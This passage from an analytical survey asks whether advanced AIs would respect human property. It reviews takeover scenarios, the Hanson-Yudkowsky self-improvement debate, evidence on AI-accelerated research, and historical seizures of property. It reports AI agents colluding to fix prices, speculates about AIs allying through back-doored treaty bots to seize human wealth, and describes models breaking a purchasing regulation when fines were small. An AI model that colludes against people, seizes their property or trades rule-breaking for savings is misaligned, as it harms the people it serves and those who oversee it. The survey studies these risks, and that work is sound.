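|---|---|---|
| Universal basic income | An equal regular payment | Its effect depends on who pays for it, and it must rise with the economy |
| Universal basic capital | A share of the income from capital | It fails to reduce inequality if people can sell their shares or collect other people's |
| Tax on capital, including chips and robots | Payments funded by the tax | Owners can move capital abroad |
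| Permits to build chips and robots | Payments funded by permit sales | The state must monitor what companies build |
| Tax on tokens | Payments funded by the tax | The income it taxes becomes a tiny part of the economy |
| Tax on consumption | Payments funded by the tax | It misses output that AI uses for its own purposes |
| Tax on land and energy | Payments funded by the tax | Natural resources earn less than 5 per cent of income today |

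*Based on Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI.*

The survey favours either universal basic capital or a basic income that is funded by a tax on capital and rises with capital income. Giving people capital has a political advantage because what they own grows with the economy automatically. With a basic income, the owners who pay the tax every year have a reason to lobby for letting it fall behind growth.

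All these policies, however, assume that AI doesn't take over, which the survey states explicitly after describing two scenarios that cast doubt on it. In one, AIs respect human property but the human share of the economy dwindles, as in the earlier example of AIs that reinvest their earnings. In the other, humans and AIs compete for land, energy or minerals, and AIs seize everything and set human incomes as they like, possibly at zero. No dividend or tax would then help, because people would have no way to collect it.

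Governments could slow the decline in the first scenario by taxing AI-owned capital heavily. But as with taxes in Salib and Goldstein's model, the more of the AIs' income a government took, the less the AIs would lose by overthrowing it.

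## Whether power would stay divided among many AIs

Most of the restraints considered so far work only if there is more than one strong party. In Assadi's account, AIs leave people's property alone because they might be robbed next by other AIs. In Thompson's, rival superintelligences have to treat people well enough that they don't move away. Neither restraint would hold if power became concentrated, either because one AI pulled far enough ahead to defeat all the others at once or because a group of AIs became so united that none of its members feared the rest.

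### The debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects blog posts from late 2008 in which the two argued about the first possibility. "Foom" is their word for an AI improving itself very quickly.

Hanson began with an imaginary company called UberTool, whose tools are good at improving one another. The company keeps its best tools secret until its costs are low enough to dominate most industries. Hanson thinks Douglas Engelbart came closest to trying such a plan in real life. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build better computer tools, and by 1968 his team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. The team lost most of its funding a few years later and never came close to dominating anything. Hanson thinks it fell short because good tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come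 from a large community of makers and users.

Hanson also listed conditions that help one competitor beat all the others. The winner's lead will be larger if quality depends on a few crucial choices, if early success makes later success easier, or if resources are easy to seize and defend. It will be smaller if competitors buy from one another, share standards or learn one another's secrets. He pointed out that our form of life seems to have wiped out every other form on Earth, while the gains from farming and industry were spread more evenly. He thought this was mainly because information had become harder to keep secret.

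Yudkowsky accepted these conditions and added others, including how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its next improvement. He thought this helped to explain why human brains took over the world and Engelbart's team did not. Engelbart's mouse makes a programmer slightly faster, while an AI can design a better AI, which can then design the next one. He also suggested that an AI could seize poorly defended computers across the internet and then defend them against other AIs. Hanson did not see why AIs would build on their own successes any faster than human teams with good tools.

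### When self-improvement speeds up

Part of this disagreement now depends on a number called r. AI researchers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computing, and r is how many times this efficiency doubles each time the total research effort to date doubles. Once AIs do all the research, more efficient software also adds researchers, because the same chips can run more copies of them.

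If r is 2 and the first doubling of total research takes a year, software becomes four times as efficient in that year, so there are four times as many virtual researchers. The next doubling requires twice as much work, but the larger workforce finishes it in six months. The one after that takes three months. If r is 0.5, software becomes only 1.4 times as efficient in the first year. The next doubling still requires twice as much work, so it takes about 17 months.

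| r | Months taken by each of the first four doublings of research | Total gain in software efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12, 17, 24, 34 | 4 times in about seven years |
| 1 | 12, 12, 12, 12 | 16 times in four years |
| 2 | 12, 6, 3, 1.5 | 256 times in under two years |

*Illustrative figures for AIs that do all the research on a fixed stock of chips.*

Progress therefore accelerates if r is above one and slows if it is below one. With r = 2, the equations imply infinite efficiency after two years, so r would have to fall as software approached physical limits.

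Davidson and Eth (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, argue that r could be high enough for AI research to accelerate in this way. One obstacle is that researchers need chips to test their ideas, and more virtual researchers would have to share the same chips. Davidson and Eth reply that better algorithms have also reduced the computing that experiments need. Davidson's follow-up, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* (2025), estimates a 60 per cent chance that the process would fit more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and a 20 per cent chance that it would fit in more than ten. Its model attributes half of recent progress to software and half to additional computing, so fitting three years of overall progress into one year through software alone would require software to improve about six times as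 fast as it has recently.

The data on r are poor. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* gives ranges for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models that include values both above and below one. Research effort is especially hard to measure, and Assadi points out that some estimates rely on stand-ins such as the number of computer science degrees awarded in Britain. He has more confidence in an estimate for computer chess, the lowest he reviews, which uses a record of developers' changes to the program Stockfish. In other fields, r is typically below one where the measurements are good, as with soybean yields, but estimates for semiconductors range from 2.5 to 5.

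Assadi thinks there is about an even chance that r has recently been above one in AI, yet he puts the chance of a software-driven explosion at only 5 to 10 per cent. Rapidly growing supplies of chips and data helped past research. An explosion would happen too quickly for anyone to build many new chips, and the AIs would have to produce their own data. They could do this for chess by playing against themselves, but they couldn't discover new facts about geography without gathering information from the outside world.

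### Evidence from inside AI companies

Much more evidence about AI's effect on AI research has appeared since Assadi's estimate. The most detailed is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. METR tentatively guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration.

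Lorica reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR says the 1.4 figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because other companies tune their models more closely to the benchmarks. Outsiders can't easily check, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

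The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, brought its dates forward mainly because of METR's findings. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) infer that AI has made progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. This fits METR's guess of 80 per cent of a doubling, which in proportional terms is 2^0.8, or 1.74. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had put the probability of such a large effect by November 2026 at under 4 per cent.

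All of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development. By then, a company would rather have only AI researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AIs able to do all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Their simpler methods, which extend recent trends, mostly give dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028. Their full model gives a median of February 2027 when they restrict it to runs that match the 1.7 figure. Several of these methods use data from Anthropic, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

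In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) calculates that superintelligence could arrive within a year if the acceleration compounds. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) finds no clear bottleneck, but accepts that the estimates could be wrong or bottlenecks could still appear.

Google DeepMind reached a different conclusion about its own work. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", although AI had automated some parts of the process. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026) adds that about 88 per cent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. But The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that the company's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu,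 described AI that helps to build its successors as a major factor in recent gains, in an interview published on 29 November.

These statements could both be true if AI sped up many steps while the slowest steps still set the pace. If a project spends half its time on coding and half on waiting for experiments, making the coding ten times faster shortens the project by only 45 per cent. The head of an AI company also has commercial reasons to emphasise rapid progress, and the October report gives specific findings, so the report is probably better evidence about the period it covers.

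METR's result makes Assadi's 5 to 10 per cent look low, because it suggests that AI is already speeding up research considerably. But it doesn't show that r is above one. Anthropic was still adding chips, and AI assistants could double the pace of research once without making each later improvement come faster than the last. Lifland and colleagues also consider a version of their forecast in which AI had sped up progress by a factor of only 1.2 in May. A rise from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months would look like the start of an explosion, but ordinary improvements in AI models could also cause it while people still direct the work.

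### How a lead could become decisive

Even very fast self-improvement might not produce a single winner, because several companies could speed up together. But a rival that stayed the same number of months behind would fall much further behind in ability. A six-month lead makes a company's software twice as efficient as its rivals' if efficiency doubles every six months, but 64 times as efficient if it doubles every month.

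The leader also needs chips. Suppose it has a tenth of the world's AI chips. With software twice as efficient as everyone else's, it can do about 18 per cent of the world's AI work. It needs software nine times as efficient to do half, and at 64 times it does 88 per cent. This calculation may understate the advantage of better software, since a thousand mediocre researchers might never find something that one brilliant researcher would. But even with most of the world's AI workers, the leader might not be able to win a war, because it might still depend on rivals for electricity, factories or weapons.

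Rivals would not stay six months behind if they could copy the leader. Lifland and colleagues think China could probably steal the training recipe for a superhuman AI researcher trained in the near future, and perhaps the model itself. Hanson expected competitors to stay close together mainly because of leaks like this. But companies are trying to prevent leaks. Anthropic, for example, told METR it had redacted information that "could accelerate other AI developers".

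A company could settle much of the dispute about r by letting AIs do research on a fixed set of chips for several months and recording how long each doubling of efficiency took. If the doubling times became shorter, r would be above one under those conditions. Outsiders would also have to compare the leading companies' unreleased models regularly to find out whether one company was pulling away. If rivals kept matching each advance within weeks while progress accelerated, that would support Hanson's view. A gap in ability that widened with every generation would support Yudkowsky's, and people might have little time to respond.

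### Copies, treaties and distrust

Even if no AI pulls far ahead, people's safety could depend on whether AIs remain separate parties. A million AI workers might be copies of only three or four models, and whether those copies act as separate parties would depend on their goals. As Gans acknowledged, copies that share a goal such as making paperclips have no conflict of interest. But if each copy's goal is to have money in its own account, the copies have as much reason to cheat one another as strangers do.

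Theft of AI models could keep companies evenly matched while making their AIs more united. If a company or country stole the leading rival's model and ran it unchanged, both would rely on AIs with the same goals. The owners would still compete, but their AIs might prefer to help each other.

AIs with different goals would have to make agreements. Some people expect them to do this by showing one another their code, so that each could check what the others would do. Assadi doubts this would work with neural networks, the kind of software behind today's AI, because nobody can read a network's plans directly from its billions of numbers, and an AI may not even understand its own network.

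Assadi finds "treaty bots" more interesting. Two AIs could jointly design a third to enforce their agreement and put it in charge of, say, their weapons. But one party might hide a back door in the treaty bot, and a less capable party might not be able to inspect the design properly.

How much this distrust matters depends on what the AIs stand to gain. Suppose two AIs each own 49.5 per cent of all wealth, people own the other 1 per cent, and the AIs could seize people's share and split it. Each AI would gain 0.5 percentage points if the treaty bot worked, but would lose all 49.5 if the other AI secretly controlled the bot. The plan is worthwhile only if the chance of a back door is below 1 per cent. If people owned half of everything and the AIs a quarter each, each AI could gain as much as it could lose, so the plan would be worthwhile at any chance below 50 per cent. An alliance against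 people would therefore need much less trust early on, while people still owned a lot.

The calculation assumes that the AIs are safe from each other without a deal. If they already feared a war among themselves, they might build a treaty bot to prevent it, whatever they thought about people. Once they trusted it, they could also use it to divide up human property.

### Experiments on collusion and cooperation

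Some experiments have tested whether today's AI agents work together when this benefits them. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer had two agents based on GPT-4 set prices for competing products over 300 rounds. The agents could see past prices and write notes to themselves, but could not communicate with each other. The researchers instructed them to maximise long-run profit and did not mention collusion. The agents soon charged more than they would have in a competitive market, and the researchers found that they did so partly to avoid a price war. When the researchers added a reminder that undercutting a rival usually brings more sales, the agents set lower prices, but these were still above the competitive level.

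More recent agents have made explicit agreements. Andon Labs, which tests AI agents by having them run simulated vending machines, reported in 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had persuaded its three competitors to fix prices at $2.50 for standard items and $3 for water.

These agents cooperated with one another at their customers' expense, which is roughly what critics fear AIs would do to people. But price-fixing requires little trust, because a seller who is betrayed loses some sales, notices the lower price and can respond in the next round. An AI that joined a plot to seize human property might lose everything to its partners before it could respond. The agents were also following instructions to pursue profits, so the results don't show whether AIs would work together against the people who instruct them.

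Copies of the same model do not always cooperate. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (2024), Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes had 12 copies of a model play a game in which one agent could give some of its resources to another, which received twice the amount. After each generation, the half with the most resources survived, and new agents learned from the survivors' strategies. Over ten generations, copies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet became increasingly generous and accumulated much more, while copies of GPT-4o did not learn to cooperate. The Claude copies accumulated even more when agents could give up resources to punish one another.

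Giorgio Piatti and colleagues found similar difficulties in *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024), where groups of agents shared resources such as the fish in a lake. If they caught too many, the fish died out. Of the 15 models tested, even the best sustained the resource in fewer than 54 per cent of runs.

Both studies gave each copy its own score to maximise, so they support the point that copies sharing a network don't necessarily share a goal. They are weaker evidence that more capable AIs would stay divided. The models are from 2024, and some of them probably failed because they planned badly, which is less common in later models. A more capable AI would be better at keeping a profitable agreement going, but it might also be better at cheating without being caught.

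A more informative test would give AIs from several companies a chance to rob a third party together, and give each AI a private chance to betray its partners for a larger reward. Researchers could vary the size of the reward and compare groups of copies of one AI with mixed groups. If the AIs kept their agreement even when betrayal was profitable and impossible to detect, the argument that they would fear one another would be much weaker. If they betrayed or reported one another, the argument would be somewhat stronger, although AIs that recognised the test might behave differently in a real situation.

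Safety researchers want tools that can read neural networks and reveal whether an AI is hiding its intentions, so that people can decide which AIs to trust. If AIs could use the same tools on one another, they could check a treaty bot for back doors, which would remove one of the main obstacles to cooperating.

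## What history shows about property, trade and unequal power

Nobody has yet seen a group of AIs decide whether to seize property from weaker owners, so both sides argue from historical cases in which some people were strong enough to take what others had. Assadi argues that AIs would leave people's property alone to protect their own. If that is right, past seizures should have done serious economic damage and made the seizers' own property less secure. The evidence for the first effect is much better than for the second.

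### War Communism in Russia

Assadi cites War Communism as evidence of economic damage. Under this policy, the Bolsheviks nationalised industry without compensation, requisitioned food from peasants and abolished private trade between 1918 and 1921. By 1921, large-scale industry produced about a fifth of what it had in 1913. The economic historians Andrei Markevich and Mark Harrison estimated in 2011 that income per head fell by just under a fifth between 1913 and 1917, and was less than half its 1913 level by 1919.

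Russia was also fighting a civil war. The fighting cut Moscow and Petrograd off from Ukrainian coal and Caspian oil, foreign powers blockaded the ports, and the army took men and trains. Output would have fallen sharply under any property law. But peasants also sowed less because the state took whatever they didn't eat, and farming recovered after Lenin replaced requisitioning with a fixed tax in March 1921. The recovery is hard to interpret, because the main fighting had ended a few months before the tax and a drought that year contributed to a famine that killed about five million people. Confiscation probably made the collapse much worse, but the size of its effect is uncertain.

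The Bolsheviks did most of this damage by taking from people who were still producing. By contrast, when landlords lost their estates in 1917 and 1918, the peasants who divided up the land went on farming. Lenin later gave producers back some security but gave the landlords and the owners of large factories nothing, and the economy still regained most of its pre-war output within about seven years. The retired teacher, who lives on dividends, is more like the landlords than the peasants.

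### Treaties and battles in North America

*Raid or Trade?* (Anderson and McChesney, 1994) models land disputes between settlers and Native Americans as a choice between fighting and buying. The choice depends on the relative costs of the two, according to a summary in The American Conservative. Better weapons lower the cost of fighting, while clear land rights that other tribes recognise lower the cost of bargaining.

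According to Reason's *The War-Treaty Ratio*, treaties far outnumbered battles in every decade from 1790 to 1840. Battles outnumbered treaties over the next three decades, and after the Civil War battles rose sharply while treaties stopped. Anderson and McChesney attribute much of this change to the creation of a standing army. Before then, settlers who wanted land had to fight for it themselves or rely on a local militia, but now federal troops would fight for them at taxpayers' expense.

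Suppose a tribe's land is worth 1,000 dollars to settlers, who have an 80 per cent chance of winning it in a fight that would cost them 500. Fighting is worth 300 dollars to them on average, so they would pay up to 700 for the land instead. If taxpayers cover 450 of the cost, fighting is worth 750 and the settlers will pay no more than 250. The tribe may still sign a treaty at that price, because it would probably lose a war.

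Counting treaties can therefore make relations look fairer than they were. *Game-Theoretic Analyses of US Settlement Allowing for Coercion and Activism* (Pardini and Espinola-Arredondo, 2020) adds a stage to the model in which settlers can use threats, violence or disruptive settlement before making an offer. In this version, settlers use coercion to lower the price, and outside support for the tribe reduces the violence and raises the payment. The paper does not test the model on data, but some prices were certainly low. According to the Independent Institute's *The Not-So-Wild, Wild West*, the Santee Sioux sold 24 million acres in Minnesota in 1851 for 1.41 million dollars, or about six cents an acre. The government then resold public land for at least 1.25 dollars an acre, although it first had to survey the land and find buyers. It also failed to pay the Sioux as promised. After a crop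 failure in 1862, they tried to take the land back, and the army hanged 38 of them after a short war.

Later work casts doubt on how much of the conflict the army explains. Del Angel, Hess and Weidenmier (2022), in *European Recessions and Native American Conflict*, studied six western military departments between 1869 and 1890, using recessions in Britain to isolate the effect of immigration. They found that immigration combined with access to railways raised the probability of a conflict by about 46 per cent, while the size of the army had no significant effect. But their data begin after the standing army had replaced the militias, so they could not test the effect of that change.

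Allen, Anderson and Diao (2026), in *Native-Settler Violence and Weak Institutions on the American Frontier*, collected data on violent encounters involving more than 200 tribes. Small groups of settlers in counties with almost no government caused most of the conflicts. Violent deaths stopped when state institutions arrived, and were fewer where the tribe was well organised and militarily strong. This is good evidence that institutions can reduce killing, but peace did not mean that Native Americans kept their land, because the institutions belonged to the settlers.

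### How the United States stopped needing consent

The early United States bought land because it was too weak to seize it. *Indigenous Nations and the Development of the U.S. Economy* (Carlos, Feir and Redish, 2022) describes a government that had little money and no standing army and feared an invasion from Canada. Native nations were dangerous enemies and could ally with European powers. By 1790 the government had concluded that buying land was cheaper than seizing it. Thomas Jefferson wrote in 1792 that he would rather send troops against settlers who intruded on Native land than pay for a war those settlers might start.

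This restraint weakened as the settler population grew from under 3 million in 1780 to 38 million in 1870. Carlos and colleagues found that Native nations were more likely to lose land once settlers moved into a neighbouring county, even after allowing for the number of settlers already on the land. They also cite an analysis of treaty texts that found the terms became harsher over the century. Congress authorised the army to remove squatters in 1807, but the army rarely did so. From 1830 Congress instead gave squatters the first right to buy, and in 1871 it ended treaty-making with Native nations.

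The Cherokees had done most of what the government had asked. They had treaties, and their farms produced a surplus. Some owned slaves, as their white neighbours did. They also used the courts, and in 1832 the Supreme Court held that Georgia's laws had no force in Cherokee territory. But Georgia wanted the land, which had become more valuable after a gold discovery. In 1835 a minority of Cherokees signed a treaty giving it up. Carlos and colleagues describe the treaty as invalid under both Cherokee and American law, but the army enforced it, driving out about 16,000 people in 1838. By the usual estimate, about a quarter of them died.

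Assadi doubts that the removal was in the interests of the United States. He attributes it to racism and to the government's inability to keep white intruders off Cherokee land, and argues that the removal made later wars more expensive because other tribes stopped trusting American offers. Those wars did become more expensive, but his argument about AIs requires that white Americans also started to fear for their own farms. Carlos and colleagues find instead that settlers' property rights grew stronger as those of Native Americans weakened. In 1840, two years after the removal, Alexis de Tocqueville wrote that the love of property was nowhere keener than in the United States. In terms of the earlier calculation of how much extra risk would make theft unprofitable, the removal added almost no risk to the settlers' own property.

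Native communities in Michigan did better. Only 651 people out of roughly 8,000 moved west, and some used their treaty payments to buy land at public auctions. Carlos and colleagues think these communities probably succeeded because fewer settlers wanted land there. In California, by contrast, more than 100 nations signed treaties in 1851, giving up about 66.5 million acres and reserving 8.5 million for themselves. The Senate rejected the treaties, and the nations lost the land without compensation. One of the state's senators explained that miners would invade any reservation with minerals and that the whole army could not remove them. People might face a similar problem with AIs if the AIs that had signed an agreement could not control the ones that hadn't.

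### India and Tasmania

Assadi points out that conquerors have often left much property alone. The British did not confiscate everything in India, and some royal houses kept their lands until 1948. At independence, some 560 princely states still covered about two-fifths of the country.

The princes kept their states partly because annexing them had proved dangerous. In the decade before 1857, the East India Company annexed several states whose rulers had died without a natural heir, which helped to provoke a rebellion that nearly ended British rule in northern India. Many princes stayed loyal to the British or helped to suppress the rebellion. In 1858 Queen Victoria promised to honour the treaties with them, and the annexations largely stopped. The British also depended on Indians to pay taxes and to fight. Before the rebellion, the Company's armies had about five Indian soldiers for every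 European.

Secure title did not always mean a secure income. In Bengal in 1793, the East India Company recognised landlords as owners in return for a fixed tax that initially took about ten-elevenths of the rent they collected. It auctioned the estates of those who fell behind. Landlords who kept their estates did well, because rents rose and the tax did not. In the 1950s, within a few years of the end of British rule, elected Indian governments that owed the landlords nothing abolished their estates, usually with partial compensation.

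Working courts did not keep poor people alive in Bengal either, where a famine killed between two and three million people in 1943. The economist Amartya Sen argued that wartime inflation had pushed the price of rice beyond what rural labourers could pay, while critics put more weight on a poor harvest. On Sen's account, people starved without anyone breaking a property rule, much as the retired teacher might if AIs outbid her for food.

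Assadi finds Tasmania the most troubling case for his argument. The British arrived in 1803, when a few thousand Aboriginal people lived on the island. The colonists wanted the land for sheep and had transported convicts to do much of the work, so they had little use for Aboriginal labour. After years of killing and disease, about 200 survivors were living in exile on a smaller island by the mid-1830s. In 1847 only 47 of them were left, though many Tasmanians today have Aboriginal ancestors.

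A government agent, George Augustus Robinson, spent several years persuading the remaining Tasmanian groups to give themselves up. This counts against Assadi's claim that negotiation was impossible because the Tasmanians had no authorities to negotiate with. The historian Henry Reynolds argues that the Tasmanians who surrendered believed they would be able to return home. On this account, the colonists could negotiate but did not need to keep their promises.

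Tasmania also counts against Thompson, who expects the worst outcome only if the weaker side can neither punish nor escape and the stronger side is short-sighted. The Tasmanians could do little to punish the colonists and could not leave the island, but the colonists were planning for the long term. They were building farms they hoped to leave to their children, which gave them more reason to want the land.

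### Slavery, emancipation and Haiti

American slavery shows that being useful doesn't guarantee rights. In 1860 owners held nearly four million people in slavery. Their market value was about three billion dollars, more than the country had invested in railways and factories combined. That value gave owners a reason to keep enslaved people alive, but also to stop them from leaving. Strong property law made enslaved people's position worse. In the Dred Scott case of 1857, the Supreme Court ruled that Congress could not ban slavery in the western territories, partly because a ban would deprive owners of their property.

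The end of slavery also suggests that an attack on one kind of property need not threaten every other kind. The Thirteenth Amendment freed everyone still enslaved in 1865 without compensating their owners. Though just, this was legally one of the largest expropriations in history. Owners of railways and northern factories did not conclude that they would be next, and investment boomed. But abolition took a war that killed more than 600,000 people, so the case does not show that property can be seized without great losses when its owners can fight.

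The French colony of Saint-Domingue, now Haiti, had about half a million enslaved people and some 30,000 white colonists. The enslaved people revolted in 1791, and France abolished slavery in 1794. In 1802 Napoleon sent an army to regain control, and the colony's people came to believe, correctly, that he meant to restore slavery. They defeated the army and declared independence in 1804. The new ruler, Jean-Jacques Dessalines, then ordered the killing of the remaining French, and his forces killed between 3,000 and 5,000 people.

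Assadi takes this as a warning that denying AIs rights would make the line between AIs and people the obvious one to fight over. The Haitian case supports him, although the massacre followed both slavery and a broken promise of freedom. Offering AIs rights that they expect people to withdraw might be no safer than offering none.

Haiti's constitution of 1805 protected property in general but barred white men from owning any, with exceptions for some Germans and Poles. The former colonists still had the backing of France, which sent warships in 1825 and demanded 150 million francs in compensation for them. The sum was later reduced to 90 million, and Haiti spent decades paying it.

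### England after 1688

Weak owners are safer if they can constrain the strong, and the best-known evidence comes from England. In 1989 the economic historian Douglass North and the political scientist Barry Weingast argued that the Glorious Revolution of 1688 made the Crown's promises believable. Earlier kings had forced subjects to lend them money, and in 1672 Charles II had suspended payments on much of his debt. After 1688 Parliament controlled taxation and met every year. Government debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697, and the interest rate on new long-term loans fell from 14 per cent in the early 1690s to 3 per cent in the 1730s. North and Weingast concluded that lenders had come to trust the government.

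Later researchers questioned the timing and the cause. In 1996 Gregory Clark found no change around 1688 in returns on land and other private assets, which suggests that private property was already secure. Nathan Sussman and Yishay Yafeh found in 2006 that the government's borrowing costs stayed high for decades afterwards and rose and fell with wars. David Stasavage argued that lenders trusted the government more when the Whigs, the party many of them supported, were in power. The reforms probably helped creditors, but a constitution alone was not enough to reassure them.

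They helped because the Crown needed money for its wars with France and because Parliament had shown it could remove a king. An AI that produced its own income would not need lenders, and people could not replace it unless they controlled something it depended on. The new constitution also protected some people far better than others. While English lenders became more secure, the same government confiscated estates in Ireland, where the share of land owned by Catholics fell from about 22 per cent in 1688 to 14 per cent in 1703.

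### Trade and war

Salib and Goldstein's case for peace through trade has much more evidence behind it, because countries have traded and fought for centuries. *Make Trade Not War?* (Martin, Mayer and Thoenig, 2008) separates two effects of trade. Trade between two countries should discourage them from fighting each other, because a war would interrupt it. But if both also trade widely with the rest of the world, each can replace the other's trade more easily, so they lose less by fighting each other.

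They tested this on military disputes between 1950 and 2000, ranging from displays of force to full wars, using more than 220,000 yearly observations of pairs of countries. They measured trade four years before each observation, so that a dispute could not have caused the change in trade, and controlled for distance, alliances, democracy and earlier conflicts. They then calculated how likely a dispute would have been in 2000 if trade had stayed at its 1970 level.

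| Trade levels assumed for the year 2000 | Yearly chance of a dispute between countries less than 1,000 km apart |
|---|---|
| Actual levels | 4.46% |
| Trade with each other at its 1970 level | 4.81% |
| Trade with everyone else at its 1970 level | 3.41% |
| Both at their 1970 levels | 3.67% |

*Estimates from Martin and colleagues.*

The growth of trade between neighbours therefore reduced their risk of conflict by about 7 per cent, while the growth of their other trade raised it by about 31 per cent. Together, the two changes raised it by 21 per cent. The effects were very small for countries more than 2,000 kilometres apart. The harmful effect of trade with other countries held up in nearly all of Martin and colleagues' tests. The peaceful effect of trade between the two countries was less certain, and disappeared when they compared each pair only with itself over time. They attribute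 this to poor trade data for countries in conflict. The question remains open, and the Cato Institute cites research that found openness to trade reduced conflict.

If the same pattern applied to AIs, trade would protect people only while AIs had few other suppliers. Early on, AIs might rely on human engineers and power companies. As they came to trade mostly with one another, they would lose less by breaking with people, even if their trade with people kept growing.

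The First World War is the standard counterexample to the idea that trade prevents war. World trade had grown for decades before 1914, and Britain was Germany's largest export market. The political scientists Erik Gartzke and Yonatan Lupu argue that the war began between countries that depended on each other much less, and that the others joined through their alliances. Austria-Hungary, for example, had closed its border to Serbian livestock in 1906, and Serbia had found other customers. Some German leaders also wanted to fight before Russia grew stronger, a commitment problem that trade did not solve. The war shows that countries with a great deal to lose can still fight, though it doesn't prove that trade is useless for keeping peace.

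### What separated protection from seizure

Four conditions recur in these cases, though none of them was enough by itself.

| Condition | Where it helped | Where it failed | Where AI would fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| A shared legal system | English lenders; Native Americans who bought land in Michigan | The Cherokees won in court and still lost their land | Shared at first, but AIs might come to run the courts and police |
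| Usefulness as workers, taxpayers or allies | Indian princes, soldiers and taxpayers | Enslaved Americans were useful but had no rights | High at first, then falling as machines replace people |
| Rival protectors | Native nations courted by European powers; French colonists compensated by Haiti | Native nations after those powers withdrew | Depends on whether power stays divided, and on whether any rival gains by helping people |
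| A small gap in power | Native nations around 1790; Indian princes after 1857 | Tasmania | Small at first, but it could grow much faster than in any of these cases |

The first condition is the one Assadi and Hanson rely on most, and the Cherokee case is the clearest warning about it. The Cherokees shared a court with the settlers, but not a legislature or an army. People would start in a stronger position than the Cherokees did, because they wrote the laws AIs would come under and would own nearly everything at first. Assadi expects people to keep that advantage if AIs join human organisations gradually. But the American case suggests gradual change can also be dangerous. Settlers and Native Americans traded, intermarried and signed treaties for generations, yet Native Americans lost most of their land as the balance of power shifted.

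The conditions tended to change together, so it is hard to tell which mattered most. Native nations lost their European allies during the same decades in which the settlers multiplied and the federal government grew stronger. There are also few cases, and most were chosen by people arguing for a side. Assadi chose India to show restraint, and critics of his view could as easily choose the Congo under Leopold II. The studies of land transfers, frontier violence, and trade and war use enough observations for statistical tests, but none isolates how far the strong respected the property of people they no longer needed.

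All the parties in these cases were human, which could bias the comparison with AI in either direction. Settlers and Native Americans fought because they needed the same land and water, while deserts or outer space might be enough for AIs. But conquerors needed food and breathable air, so they had no reason to make a territory uninhabitable. An AI that needed only minerals and electricity might not be restrained in this way.

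## How today's AI systems and AI companies respond to incentives

Historical cases can only suggest how AIs would treat weaker owners, but researchers can test directly whether today's AI systems behave better when punishment for breaking a rule becomes likelier or harsher. In Thompson's zinc game, the AI buys the zinc once punishment is likely enough. Legal scholars disagree about how far real systems would do the same. *How to Count AIs* (2026) argues that competent AI agents will respond to liability and punishment even if nobody trained them to, as long as the penalty affects their goals and they learn about it. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) considers an AI that knows every law and aims to make as much profit as it legally can. Such an AI might exploit loopholes too complicated for people to notice, and the threat of sanctions would not prevent that.

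### A purchasing bot that faces a fine

The closest test of Thompson's prediction is *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* by Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026). They had twelve language models act as a purchasing bot in a simulated company's chat system and recommend one of five suppliers of printer toner. The cheapest supplier charged $2,800, while the cheapest with an environmental certificate charged $5,200 and took five days longer to deliver. The bot's instructions were to watch costs, and they also mentioned a state regulation requiring certified suppliers for purchases above $1,000.

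Breaking the rule therefore saved the company 2,400 dollars. The researchers varied what the bot read about enforcement:

| Audit | Fine | Chance of a fine at which breaking the rule stops saving money |
|---|---|---|
| Not mentioned | None | None |
| "Unlikely" | $2,400 | 100% |
| "Possible" | $4,800 | 50% |
| "Likely" | $7,200 | 33% |

*Fines from Okamoto and colleagues. The last column is the $2,400 saved divided by the fine.*

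A model that only minimised expected cost would break the rule when there was no penalty or only a small, unlikely fine, and obey it when the fine was large and likely. Several models behaved differently. When the instructions said that the regulation "requires" certified suppliers, Gemini 3 Flash always obeyed if no penalty was mentioned, obeyed only 34 per cent of the time with a small, unlikely fine, and always obeyed again with a large, likely one. Gemma 4's compliance fell from 100 per cent with no penalty mentioned to 48 per cent with the small fine. Five of the twelve models obeyed every time in both of those cases.

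The small fine had a worse effect when the instructions said only that the state had passed a regulation. Grok 4.1 Fast then fell from 60 to 8 per cent, and Kimi K2.5 from 93 to 40. Okamoto and colleagues compare this to a study of day-care centres by the economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini, in which parents collected their children late more often after the centres introduced a fine. The parents seemed to treat the fine as the price of extra childcare. A small fine may similarly suggest to a bot that its company can pay to ignore the rule.

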